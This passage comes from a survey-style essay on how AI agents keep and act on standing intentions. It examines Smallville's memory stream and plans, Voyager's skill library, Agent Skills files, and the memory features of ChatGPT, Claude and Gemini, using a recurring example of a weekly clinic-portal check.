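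A reflection affects an agent's behavior only when the program retrieves it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of safety risks in agents with memory, reports that retrieval from this type of memory mostly returns verbatim observations and less often reflections.

### Plans as entries in the same stream

Without plans, Klaus ate lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was a sensible choice each time the program chose his next action. A plan entry prevents this by giving an action a location, a starting time and a duration. One of Klaus's entries has him reading and taking notes for a research paper at his dormitory desk for 180 minutes from 9 a.m.

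The model plans a character's day by writing five to eight broad items, based on summaries of the character and the previous day. For Eddy Lin, a music student, one item is to work on a composition from one to five in the afternoon. The program saves the plan in the stream and has the model divide it into hourly steps, with brainstorming at one and a break at four. The model then divides these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, such as a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05, and tidying the workspace at 4:50. Because plans tend to change, the program works out these details only for the near future.

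At each time step, the program stores what the character perceives and uses the model to decide whether the character should continue with its plan or react. A character who sees an easel while painting will probably continue. When John comes home and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the output is that he should ask Eddy about his composition, and the program regenerates John's plan from that moment.

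A character therefore follows its plan by default, which is a modest form of commitment. The commitment is weakest when the model decides whether the character should react to an observation, because Smallville has nothing like the filter that Bratman and colleagues proposed for options that conflict with a plan. The model evaluates each observation afresh. The sample prompt in the paper gives John's current status and some background on Eddy but omits what John still has to do that day, so the model can send him off to chat without any information about what the chat will displace.

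*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related architecture to simulate an office and gives the plan an explicit weight. The program scores each possible next activity on how well it fits the day's plan and how well it fits the immediate situation, and the two scores count equally. An activity that conflicts with the plan scores lower but can still be chosen.

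A plan in Smallville covers only one day. Feng and colleagues note that the original paper does not explain how the program summarises the previous day, and they assume that it searches for the previous day's plan. If so, an aim that was absent from yesterday's plan can enter today's only through the summary of the character. The program builds that summary by searching for the character's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feelings about recent progress in life. None of these searches is particularly suited to finding an errand for a friend.

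### Reflections and plans on the five checks

| Check | Reflection | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| States an aim | Rarely; it usually describes someone | Partly: it gives an activity and a time, but often no result to achieve |
| Survives the session | Yes | The text stays in the stream, but the plan is in force for one day |
| Comes up without a request | Only if it ranks high enough for some other query | Yes, on its day |
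| Governs action | Indirectly, when it influences a plan or an answer | Yes, until the model decides to react to something |
| Can be revised and retired | New reflections join the old ones | Easy to revise, but it has no status and no stated reason for stopping |

Plans come much closer to standing intentions than reflections do. Their main shortcoming is that they end when the scheduled time runs out, even if the goal hasn't been met. Klaus stops taking notes after three hours, whether or not he has enough. The clinic errand would likewise end when its time ran out, with or without an appointment.

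### What the interviews measured

In their main evaluation, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two simulated days, asking 25 questions about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For each character, they collected answers from the full architecture, from three versions with restricted access to the stream, and from a crowdworker who had watched a replay of the character's life. One hundred participants then ranked the answers by believability.

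The researchers converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which are similar to chess ratings. The full architecture scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflections and 25.64 without reflections or plans. The crowdworkers scored 22.95, and a version with no access to the memory stream scored 21.21. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory.

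*Generative Agents* reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom versions of the architecture. In TrueSkill, a standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating rather than variation among the answers, so the figure is hard to interpret as an effect size. The ranking is still solid evidence that observations, reflections and plans all help a character give believable answers.

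The generative agents evaluation is weaker evidence about intentions. All versions of a character shared the same two-day history, and the memory restrictions applied only while the character answered questions. Asking a character what it will be doing at ten tomorrow tests only retrospective memory. Later benchmarks of delayed tasks, which include reflection as a baseline, test whether an agent acts at the planned time. The evaluation also had no version that removed plans but kept reflections, so the 1.24-point drop from removing plans applies only to an agent that has already lost its reflections.

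### The Valentine's Day party

In the second experiment, Park and colleagues observed what the characters did. They gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café from five to seven on 14 February, then ran the town for two days without intervening further. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating with help from her friend Maria. Maria invited Klaus, and the researchers had written her crush on him into her description. By the end, twelve characters besides Isabella had heard about the party, and the researchers traced each case to a conversation in the stream.

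Five of the twelve invited agents came. In interviews, three of the other seven cited conflicts. One of them, a painter named Rajiv, was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested in attending but had made no plan to come on the day.

The four agents who spoke favourably of the party but didn't attend are the most informative cases. They had the invitation in memory, but the party never got into their plans for the day, and in this architecture the plan determines where a character goes. In everyday terms, they had an intention and didn't keep it. On the stricter account of Bratman and colleagues, they may never have adopted one, since liking an option is different from settling on it.

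Retrieval can also return an intention without the context that makes sense of it. When the researchers asked Tom about the party, he was unsure whether there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved the entry about the discussion but not the one about the invitation.

Isabella herself pursued her aim through to the event, which is the paper's best result on intentions. But the researchers put the aim in her starting memories, and she had to keep it for less than two days. The program also uses those memories to write the summary included in many of her prompts, so the aim may have come up far more often than a guest's invitation did. The experiment shows an agent working out the steps towards a given goal and recruiting others, but not forming a goal through reflection.

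Characters can also follow a plan they have adopted when it no longer makes sense. *IMPACT* (2026), a simulation of a household in Pompeii, points out that in such systems an agent may go through with a planned social activity even if the other person hasn't arrived. The plans don't record the conditions they depend on, so agents coordinate only when their separate plans happen to align.

### Whether reflections change later goals

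*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) argues that reflective agents can summarise a lesson but that no enduring disposition changes as a result. The paper makes this claim about the literature to introduce a rival design, and the claim is probably too sweeping. Klaus's choice of Maria over Wolfgang shows that a reflection can change a stated preference. It is harder to say whether a reflection changes what an agent sets out to do, but recent simulations suggest that this depends mostly on where the program sends the reflection.

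*CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, gives each reflection four fields: the context in which a tendency applies, the tendency itself, the evidence, and its implication for future behaviour. At the end of each simulated day, the model proposes up to four reflections, and the program merges those that agree with older ones and adds at most three as new entries. Unlike any field in Smallville's reflections, the fourth field concerns the future, but it describes how a person with this tendency is likely to behave. For example, "Tends to avoid the metro at rush hour" has consequences for what the agent does tomorrow but isn't a task to complete.

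Agents in the transport simulation *GATSim* (2025) keep a long-term reflection that is meant to track commitments, unfinished tasks and plans that span several days. Each day the model receives the previous day's reflection and plan, along with other recent material, then updates the reflection and writes a new plan. If traffic prevents an errand one day, the reflection should carry it over to the next. This kind of "reflection" is close to a to-do list, and it can change later goals because the program feeds it directly into planning.

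The same paper reports that on the first day of a simulation, one agent wrote that traffic on a certain avenue had been "consistently congested", although it had no experience of the road. An invented reflection like this can alter a plan as easily as an accurate one. Agents also broke agreements: members of a household would agree on who would pick up a child, and then one of them would revise the day's plan without renegotiating. By the standard of Levesque and colleagues, an agent that drops a shared goal must tell the other agent.

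*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin et al., 2026) keeps goals entirely separate from descriptions. Its simulated people have fixed traits and habits, plus a changing set of "Stage Goals", such as submitting a paper. A goal stays active and keeps its progress when the person turns to something else. It closes only when there is evidence for each of its completion conditions, and that evidence may have to come from someone else. In one example, a product launch stays pending because the bank has not yet replied.

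After 60 simulated days, the simulation continued for two weeks with and without new Stage Goals. At first, the existing goals kept the characters busy. By the second week, characters without new goals had no active project in 30% of time slots, compared with 1% in the full system, and the average length of new series of related actions fell from 8.7 actions to 2.0. One character gradually stopped coordinating cover for breaks and just took breaks.

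Some of this was inevitable, since characters who can't form new goals will eventually run out of them. Less predictably, the score for consistency with each character's history rose from 53.6 to 58.5, even as the characters undertook less. Each condition was run only once, with ten characters, and the experiment removed goals, not reflections. Still, it suggests that a rich description of a person, which reflections provide, does little to sustain projects without a separate source of goals.

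### The clinic request in a memory stream

Suppose an assistant runs on Smallville's architecture and the user makes the clinic request on a Wednesday morning. The program stores the request as an observation, and the model gives it a modest importance rating because checking a web page is fairly mundane. Reflection that evening may add only that the user worries about access to medical care.

Thursday's planning prompt includes a summary of Wednesday, which may well mention the clinic, but nothing is due that day. Friday's prompt summarises Thursday, when nothing happened about the clinic, and Monday's summarises Sunday. The three searches behind the assistant's own summary are also unlikely to return the request, because they are about its character, occupation and progress. The paper describes no search for things due on the day, so Monday's plan probably omits the check.

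The program could also retrieve the clinic request when the user appears and asks for a soup recipe, because it searches the stream for memories of the assistant's relationship with the user before the assistant responds. The model then has to identify the day as Monday. The sample prompts in Park and colleagues give little reason to be confident that it would. One gives the date as 13 February 2023 without a weekday, and another calls 13 February a Wednesday, although in 2023 it was a Monday.

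Because recency decays, each failure to retrieve the request makes another more likely. After five days without retrieval, its recency is 0.55. Retrieving it every Monday resets the decay, so recency never falls below 0.43. If the program misses one Monday, recency falls to 0.19 by the next, and after a month without retrieval it is 0.03. Rescaling hardly changes these numbers in a long stream. *GATSim* recommends decay rates of 0.90 or 0.95 per day, which leave 0.04 or 0.21 after a month. It also gives entries an expiry date that depends on their importance, so an errand with a low rating could disappear before it was due. Fading is reasonable for memories of breakfast, but an intention for next month should become easier to retrieve as its date approaches.

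The architecture could handle the request with a small change. Plan entries already contain a date and time, so the program could write an entry for the coming Monday when the user makes the request, and select it by date instead of by score. Each Monday's check would have to create the entry for the following Monday. *GATSim* already supports part of this, because its retrieval can compare the time and place of an entry with those of the query. However, it multiplies the two matches, so an entry that matches in time but not in place scores zero on that measure. This could be a problem for a portal that has no location in the city.

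The assistant might still miss the stop condition. Suppose it checks for an appointment every Monday, and one Tuesday the user mentions a new doctor. At first the remark is more recent than the request, which helps if the program retrieves both. But each Monday's check retrieves the request and makes it count as recent again. If nothing retrieves the remark, it counts as less recent every week, even though it is the reason to stop looking.

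## Skill libraries: Voyager and its successors

Plans in Smallville list what a character will do and when, but a skill library stores how to do it. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools, and that keeps the programs it has used successfully. Minecraft has no storyline or final goal, so the researchers built a separate component to give Voyager things to do.

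### How Voyager learns a skill

Voyager runs GPT-4 in a loop. In the first call, named the automatic curriculum, the model reads the game state and proposes one task, such as "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe". In the next call, it writes a JavaScript program for the task. The program runs in the game, which returns progress messages ("I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks") and any errors in the code. In one case, GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", got an error because the game has no such item, and made a wooden axe instead.

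A separate GPT-4 call then checks, mostly from the agent's inventory, whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the call returns advice for the next attempt. After four failed attempts, Voyager adds the task to a list of failures and gets another task from the curriculum.

When an attempt succeeds, GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences, and Voyager stores the program under the embedding of that description. For a later task, GPT-3.5 writes general advice on how to do it. Voyager combines this advice with the latest game messages to form a query, then puts the five programs with the best-matching descriptions into the code-writing prompt. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill was among the top five 96.5% of the time and ranked first 80.2% of the time.

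The examples in Voyager's prompts illustrate how a skill is created and reused. Suppose the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the first program leaves the agent with a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The checking call reports failure and returns advice to craft the pickaxe at the table from three planks and two sticks. The next program does so, and Voyager stores it as craftWoodenPickaxe. Later the curriculum sets the task of mining eight blocks of cobblestone, which the agent can't do without a pickaxe. With the stored skill in its prompt, GPT-4 writes a program that checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and calls craftWoodenPickaxe if there is none. The program then explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. If this works, Voyager stores the program as a skill too, and later programs can call it.

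### Where the aims are

Whether the agent still has the goal of getting a pickaxe depends on the curriculum's prompt and isn't recorded in craftWoodenPickaxe. The fixed part of the prompt gives the agent's "ultimate goal", which is to discover as many diverse things as possible, and says the next task should be new and not too hard. It also rules out building shelters, even at night. The changing part lists the agent's surroundings, inventory, and completed and failed tasks.

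When a task succeeds, Voyager adds the program to the library and the task to the completed list, so it keeps the skill but drops the task as a goal. When a task fails, Voyager discards the code and keeps the task's name under the heading "Failed tasks that are too hard". The curriculum may propose the task again later, so this list is Voyager's closest equivalent to a record of unfinished tasks, but it doesn't include a time or condition for trying again.

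Voyager has a standing aim in the fixed part of its prompt. Every curriculum call includes this aim automatically, and it shapes what the agent does next. But the researchers wrote it, and nothing that happens in the game can complete or change it. The model also proposes its own aims, which last for at most four attempts each.

The code-writing prompt also keeps triggers out of the library. It forbids event listeners, which make a program wait for something to happen and then respond, and it forbids infinite loops, probably so that every program ends and the checking call can judge the result. Under these rules, no stored skill can wait for nightfall and then start by itself.

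Some programs keep a trace of the task that produced them. The prompt asks for generic functions, yet the library includes `smeltFiveRawIron` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`. The "Ten" in the second name is how many blocks the agent mines if a later program calls the function, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to call it.

### Removing the curriculum or the library

Wang and colleagues tested each component by removing or replacing it. In one version, the agent's next task was to obtain an item drawn at random from 101 that Voyager had obtained before. This agent discovered 93% fewer distinct items than the full Voyager, because many tasks are too hard when they come in the wrong order.

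This shows how much depends on choosing aims that the agent can reach. It doesn't show what a library does without aims, because the random version still had a task at every step. Voyager's pseudocode is better evidence on that point, because the function that retrieves skills takes a task as its input. Without a task, Voyager would retrieve no skills and write no code.

Without the library, the agent tended to plateau in the later stages. Wang and colleagues report how many rounds of prompting each version needed to reach a milestone, but they don't give a percentage for the plateau effect. The lower half of the table comes from a later test in a new world.

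| Goal | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| First wooden tool | 6 rounds | 7 rounds |
| First stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| First iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| First diamond tool | 102 (1 run of 3) | Not reached |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (2 runs of 3) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| New world: compass | 18 | 26 |

All three runs succeeded unless the table gives another number. In the first world, the agent without a library kept setting itself tasks and reached the early milestones about as fast as the agent with one. It fell behind when tasks built on earlier ones, although the difference at the diamond stage is a single run. Both ablations are consistent with the agent getting its goals from the curriculum and the skills to reach them from the library.

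A third ablation removed the checking call, and the number of items fell by 73%. This call determines when a task is done and the agent can move on, and every standing intention needs some component that does this.

### What the library carried into a new world

Voyager's results were impressive in 2023 but are now mainly of historical interest. The full system found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. It travelled 2.3 times as far and reached milestones up to 15.3 times faster. That last figure is for making wooden tools, which took AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals, 92 rounds on average. It is a rough estimate, because there were only three runs, with a spread of 72 rounds. The researchers also had to adapt the other agents to Minecraft, since no existing language-model agent worked there without modification.

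For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks. GPT-4 divided each task into subgoals. The skill library reduced the number of rounds by a fifth to a half. AutoGPT failed every attempt without the library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it.

The programs transferred competence to the new world. The researchers supplied the tasks, so the test couldn't have shown whether any aims transferred too, and the pseudocode gives no reason to expect that they did. Copying the lists of completed and failed tasks would have transferred something closer to an aim, since the curriculum uses them to work out what is left to try. Even these lists would need correcting, because an agent that has "completed" mining wood starts the new world without any.

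### Skill stores since Voyager

Later designers have mostly kept skills separate from goals. In the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a skill can be code, written instructions or a diagram of steps, but its purpose is always to preserve a way of doing something.

Many of these stores are distilled from an agent's past runs, often without the goals. *TeleTune* (2026) builds workflows for office software from recorded actions alone, because its records contain no goals. An example in the original prompt had a goal above each sequence of actions, and the *TeleTune* version deletes those lines. The prompt in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) includes an instruction to leave out "one-off customer or employee values". This is sensible for a procedure that many customers will use, but it would remove the details that tie an errand to a particular person.

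*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies instead of step-by-step routines, and draws them from failed runs as well as successful ones. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson. When a new task arrives, the program finds similar entries and adds them to the model's instructions. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of tasks without a memory, 44.1% with stored workflows and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. The agent must finish each task before it sees the next, so it never has to carry an aim from one task to another.

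Deployed agents now usually store a skill as a file of instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format for the company's Claude models, and Anthropic made it an open standard in December 2025. A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and then the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. People write most of these files, but the agent can write some. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a skill called /verify that builds and runs the user's app. If Claude Code has no instructions for building and running the app, it works out how and saves what worked as a new skill file, much as Voyager does.

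### What makes an agent load a skill

At the start of a session, the agent sees only the name and description of each skill. According to the Agent Skills standard's own site, it reads the full instructions when a task matches the description. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that loading skills on demand used fewer tokens and was more reliable than loading every skill in full, but was slower. Loading on demand also requires the model to decide from a sentence or two whether to open the file.

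Models differ widely in how they decide whether to load a skill. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gave agents 83 skills for finding flaws in blockchain programs. In the same coding tool, GPT-5.5 loaded skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro loaded none. In a small test in *mimeo* (2026), the agent opened an installed skill in 5 of 16 runs. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some models make the opposite error, loading a skill almost regardless of whether any available skill is relevant.

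These errors compound when a job needs several skills. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate that an agent with a 0.6 probability of loading each of four skills will load all four only about 13% of the time, if the decisions are independent. They plan to run 20,400 trials to measure the actual rates.

*ReSkill* (2026) leaves less to the model. A coded trigger first decides whether a skill enters the prompt, and the model then judges from a "when_to_use" text whether the skill applies. Before adopting a new skill whose trigger is a pattern of actions, the system estimates how often that trigger would have fired in past episodes and, by default, rejects the skill if the result is below half. This keeps out skills that would go unused, but it would also reject a rule for a rare event, even an important one.

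### "Whenever X happens, do Y"

Most skill descriptions include a condition for using the skill. One sample in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*, includes "Use when the user asks what changed". This condition is a request, so the skill is plainly a procedure for answering it. An instruction such as "whenever a build fails, tell Ana" is harder to classify because its trigger leads to an action that nobody has to request each time.

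This can reasonably be called an intention. It has the same parts as the event-based intentions that psychologists study, and it stays in force across sessions until someone cancels it. If a build breaks and Ana hears nothing, the agent has failed to do something it was supposed to do, whereas a procedure for fixing builds hasn't failed just because nobody uses it. The rule has no end point, but people have general intentions like this too, such as locking the door whenever they leave the house, and each broken build does give the agent something definite to do.

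The case against counting such skills as commitments starts from Bratman and colleagues' distinction between recipes and adopted plans. An agent may have many downloaded skills that contain the word "whenever" without being committed to any of them. The program's instructions may also discourage commitment. The prompt in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) describes skills as "optional aids, not mandatory procedures". *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill "is not self-executing", since the agent has to decide whether it applies and when to abandon it. If the model decides afresh whether to tell Ana each time a build breaks, it isn't committed to telling her. Some component also has to detect the broken build.

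Claude Code separates the two cases in practice. If Claude skips a rule that must hold every time, Anthropic advises the user to move the rule into a hook, a command that the program runs whenever a certain event occurs, whether or not the model is following the skill. Similarly, if the user's project has a skill named "verify", Claude Code tells Claude to run it right before each commit (a saved set of changes), except for changes to documentation or tests. Claude Code would not give that instruction if the same skill were named "check-app". The skill file supplies the procedure under either name, but the instruction to run it before each commit comes from Claude Code.

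The sentence "whenever X happens, do Y" can express a standing intention, but the agent holds that intention only if something reliably triggers Y when X happens. A simple test is to make X happen while the user is asking for something else. If Y doesn't follow, the file contained only a conditional procedure. A hook would pass this test but could still fall short of an intention, because it keeps running after the reason for it has gone unless its author planned for that.

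### The clinic request as a skill

Suppose the assistant saves the clinic request as a skill file. Its description is "Gets the user an appointment at the clinic. Use every Monday until the user finds another doctor." Its instructions cover logging in to the portal, picking a slot and confirming it.

The file passes the first of the five checks because it states an aim. A skill distilled from earlier bookings would probably fail it. *SkillFM* (2026), for instance, prompts the model to give the ordered steps, the prerequisites and a general "goal pattern", and to leave out incidental details. The resulting skill would explain how to book appointments but wouldn't record that this user is waiting for one.

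The skill file also survives the session without being summarised, but its description can be dropped from the prompt. Claude Code limits its list of skills to 1% of the context window by default. When the list is too long, it drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the agent uses least. A skill for a weekly errand would be a likely candidate to lose its description, including the words "every Monday", and keep only its name in the prompt.

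The skill does about as well on the third check as an entry in core memory, because its description is usually in the prompt but its file doesn't start a call.

A scheduled task with the skill as its prompt would solve this if the user sets it up carefully. Anthropic's cloud sessions don't read personal skills on the user's own machine, so a scheduled run there would report that it couldn't find the skill. For skills with side effects, such as booking an appointment, Anthropic recommends a setting that stops Claude from loading them on its own. That setting also stops scheduled tasks from running the skill, so a careful user could switch off the Monday checks by accident.

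Once the skill is loaded, the agent has a good chance of following it. The instructions stay in the conversation, and if the program summarises it, the program restores up to the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill. The agent can follow the steps and adapt them if the portal has changed, which a bare reminder wouldn't help it do.

A skill library does worst on the fifth check. Anyone can edit or delete the file, but it has no status field, and nothing in the format prompts the agent to close it. As with core memory, the agent may connect a remark about a new doctor with the errand if the description is in the prompt. After a successful booking, the errand is more likely to stay open by mistake, because a skill library keeps skills that succeed.

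## Memory in consumer assistants: ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Memory blocks and skill files are mostly for developers. Most other people know agent memory from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Gemini began drawing on past chats in February 2025, as Citron announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (2025). ChatGPT had used only a list of saved memories until that April, when it also began drawing on past chats, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Anthropic gave Claude's memory to business customers first, as it announced in *Bringing memory to teams at work*, and the feature reached all users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University.

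A user might phrase the clinic request to any of these assistants as "Remember to check the clinic's portal every Monday." This is a request for prospective memory, but the assistants' memory features mostly handle requests of the form "remember that". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's help text of January 2026, which gives the example "Remember that I am vegetarian when you recommend a recipe." This memory changes an answer once the user has asked for a recipe.

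### Memory, custom instructions and scheduled tasks

A user could put the clinic request in any of three features, which are easy to confuse.

| Feature | What it holds | What brings it into use | Main limit for an errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Facts, preferences and ongoing projects, many of them inferred from chats | A message from the user | It starts nothing |
| Custom instructions | The user's own rules about how the assistant should respond | A message from the user | They start nothing, and the user has to keep them up to date |
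| Scheduled task | A prompt and a time | A clock | It can go on after the reason for it has gone |

As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* defines custom instructions as direct guidance from the user about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. Gemini has a similar feature, "instructions for Gemini". People mostly use such rules to set the style of responses, such as short answers or metric units, so the rules are operators in Ai's classification. A user could also write, "On Mondays, check the clinic's portal before you answer anything else." Like an entry in core memory, this rule only partly passes the third check, because it has an effect only if the user opens a chat that day.

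Scheduled tasks let an assistant act at a set time, which memory alone does not. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in January 2025, and Google added a similar feature, scheduled actions, to Gemini that June. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks for Claude, including some that can use skill files.

Proactive updates combine memory with a schedule. OpenAI launched one such feature, Pulse, in September 2025. At launch, ChatGPT used memory and past chats to choose topics, researched them overnight and presented the results in the morning. A memory about the clinic could therefore lead ChatGPT to do some work without a message from the user. But ChatGPT could choose from a wide range of topics, and an article about shorter waiting lists would have been as acceptable a result as checking the portal.

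### What the assistants save

As of October 2026, ChatGPT has two versions of memory, and some users can switch between them. The older version keeps a list of saved memories, each a detail that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saved as useful context. The newer version continually updates a broader summary. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that the newer version was the default by September 2026. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

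OpenAI calls the background process behind the newer version "dreaming". In its 2026 announcement, quoted by Zaman and Hoque, the company writes that dreaming learns from many conversations to "synthesize ChatGPT's memory state". Letta uses the same word for its background agents, which also revise what the assistant knows. According to Windows Report, OpenAI's own scores rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for factual recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for long-term accuracy. Judging by their names, all three scores measure the content of ChatGPT's answers, so they don't show whether it would act on an errand when the time came.

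Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's conversations, refreshed every 24 hours. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had moved users to a new system, apart from some on Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In the new system, Claude saves separate topics during the chat, either on its own or when the user says "remember this". If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can take account of it, whereas the old summary might have been a day behind.

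Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers includes the user's role, the people and places in their life, their preferences, and "project details and ongoing work". Ongoing work is the closest to a pending errand. But everything on the list is context to help Claude work with the user, so an entry about the clinic would be background on the user's life rather than a task for Claude to do.

Gemini users can type in information for it to remember, or ask it to remember something during a chat, according to Google's undated help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini also picks up details and preferences from past chats. Google turned this setting on by default when it introduced it in 2025, according to *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. In March 2026, Google was gradually releasing Personal Intelligence, which also lets Gemini use data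 from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search and YouTube. At that point, the feature required a paid plan and was open only to adults in the United States who used Gemini in English.

### How a memory reaches a new conversation

The companies explain less about this step. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT always considered saved memories in its responses unless the user deleted them, which would make them much like core memory. OpenAI's undated help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises using them for anything that ChatGPT should "always keep in mind". In October 2026, OpenAI wrote more generally that ChatGPT selects relevant information and looks for context when this is likely to improve a response. *Memory in ChatGPT* doesn't explain how ChatGPT determines relevance, or whether every prompt includes the newer summary.

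Anthropic's help page similarly does not specify whether Claude loads all its topics into a new conversation or only some. Paying users also have a separate feature for searching past chats, in which Claude retrieves passages through a visible tool call. Google wrote in 2025 that Gemini uses information from relevant chats, but did not describe how it finds them.

If the assistant loads every memory, the clinic request is in the prompt in any chat on a Monday, but if it loads only memories relevant to the user's message, the request can stay out of the prompt, as it does when MemGPT keeps it in archival storage.

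### What the user can see and change

Users can read, edit or delete each saved topic on Claude's settings page. They can also pause memory, which keeps the topics but stops Claude from using them or adding more, or reset it, which deletes everything. Deleting a conversation does not delete the topics that came from it.

ChatGPT's newer summary gives a less complete view. OpenAI says the summary is a high-level overview that may omit details, and that the sources listed under a response may not include everything that shaped it. The user can correct the summary or delete what it shows, but the delete option also turns memory off. "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to something but leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files or connected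 apps.

In March 2026, Google instructed users who wanted to remove information that Gemini had taken from a connected app to delete every chat containing it and also disconnect the app. Google warned that Gemini could take days to reflect changes to an app's data.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured how much of an assistant's memory a user can see. They invented two people with 83 personal details each and set up free accounts for them in June and July 2026. These users mentioned the details while asking for help with everyday tasks, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the memory. They looked at the memory page, asked each assistant what it remembered, and asked about every detail separately. A detail counted as stored if any of these methods revealed it.

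| Assistant | Stored | Visible on the memory page | Mentioned when asked what it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% |

The tests used only two invented people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The tests of Claude may also have used its older memory system, because Claude had only recently moved to topics at the end of August. But the gap for ChatGPT is large, so a user who doesn't find the clinic on the memory page cannot conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten it. Jarin and colleagues discuss categories including health, family, finances and preferences, but not goals or pending tasks.

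### What donated memories contain

The best evidence about real memories comes from Dash and colleagues, who studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe. The users had requested copies of their data under European privacy law and gave them to the researchers. The exported conversations record each call to "bio", the tool that writes to memory. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

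Only 4% of the entries followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "save". The researchers searched for a short list of such terms, so they may have missed requests worded differently, but ChatGPT evidently saved most of the entries without being asked. Zaman and Hoque found nearly the same share, 4.6%, in 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They collected their data in February 2026, and their search allowed for spelling mistakes and several languages.

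Dash and colleagues also used GPT-4o to code each entry for seven kinds of mental state, and an entry could have more than one. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with the model 93% of the time on average. Of all entries, 52% described at least one mental state. Among those, 73% described desires, a category that includes goals, and 16% described intentions (roughly 38% and 8% of all entries).

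These figures are about the user's aims, so they don't show that ChatGPT's memory is full of standing intentions of its own. The coding instructions define an intention as something that a person explicitly intends or commits to doing, and one example is "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation," which ChatGPT can't do for the user. Neither study has a category for jobs that the assistant has taken on, so their results can't show how many there were. A stored job could have been coded as a desire or an intention, or left out of every category.

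In several of Dash and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT turned a request into a description of the person who made it. One user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT saved that the user wanted to improve their energy levels by adjusting their diet. Another asked for help with questions to put to an employer, and ChatGPT saved that the user was preparing for a job interview. The clinic request would probably become a similar description, such as "User is looking for an appointment at the clinic." These descriptions are mostly accurate. GPT-4o judged 77% of all entries to be direct statements or paraphrases of what users had written, and found weak or no support for 9%.

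Zaman and Hoque's data show that ChatGPT did save this sort of information. They used a language model to look for health data, and it labelled 187 entries (2.7%) as naming a hospital, clinic or doctor. Their overall figure for health is less reliable because two of the model's results contradict each other. It found health information in 41% of the entries, but also gave 82% of them the lowest risk score, which the instructions reserve for entries with no personal health data.

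All of this evidence concerns ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque say that, to the best of their knowledge, the data export no longer contained memory entries in September 2026. If so, researchers can't use donated exports to find out whether the newer summary preserves errands any better.

### The clinic request as a saved memory

ChatGPT's older list keeps a saved memory about the clinic until someone deletes it. The newer summary may reword or drop it, because OpenAI says information from past chats changes as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. Neither the list nor the summary makes ChatGPT start the Monday check.

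The newer version has an advantage when the user mentions a new doctor. A process that revises the whole summary could connect the remark with the clinic and remove the old request. With the list, ChatGPT might add "User has a new GP" and leave the clinic entry unchanged. A user who notices the old entry might select "Don't mention this again", but this would be a poor way to cancel the errand because it only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the clinic.

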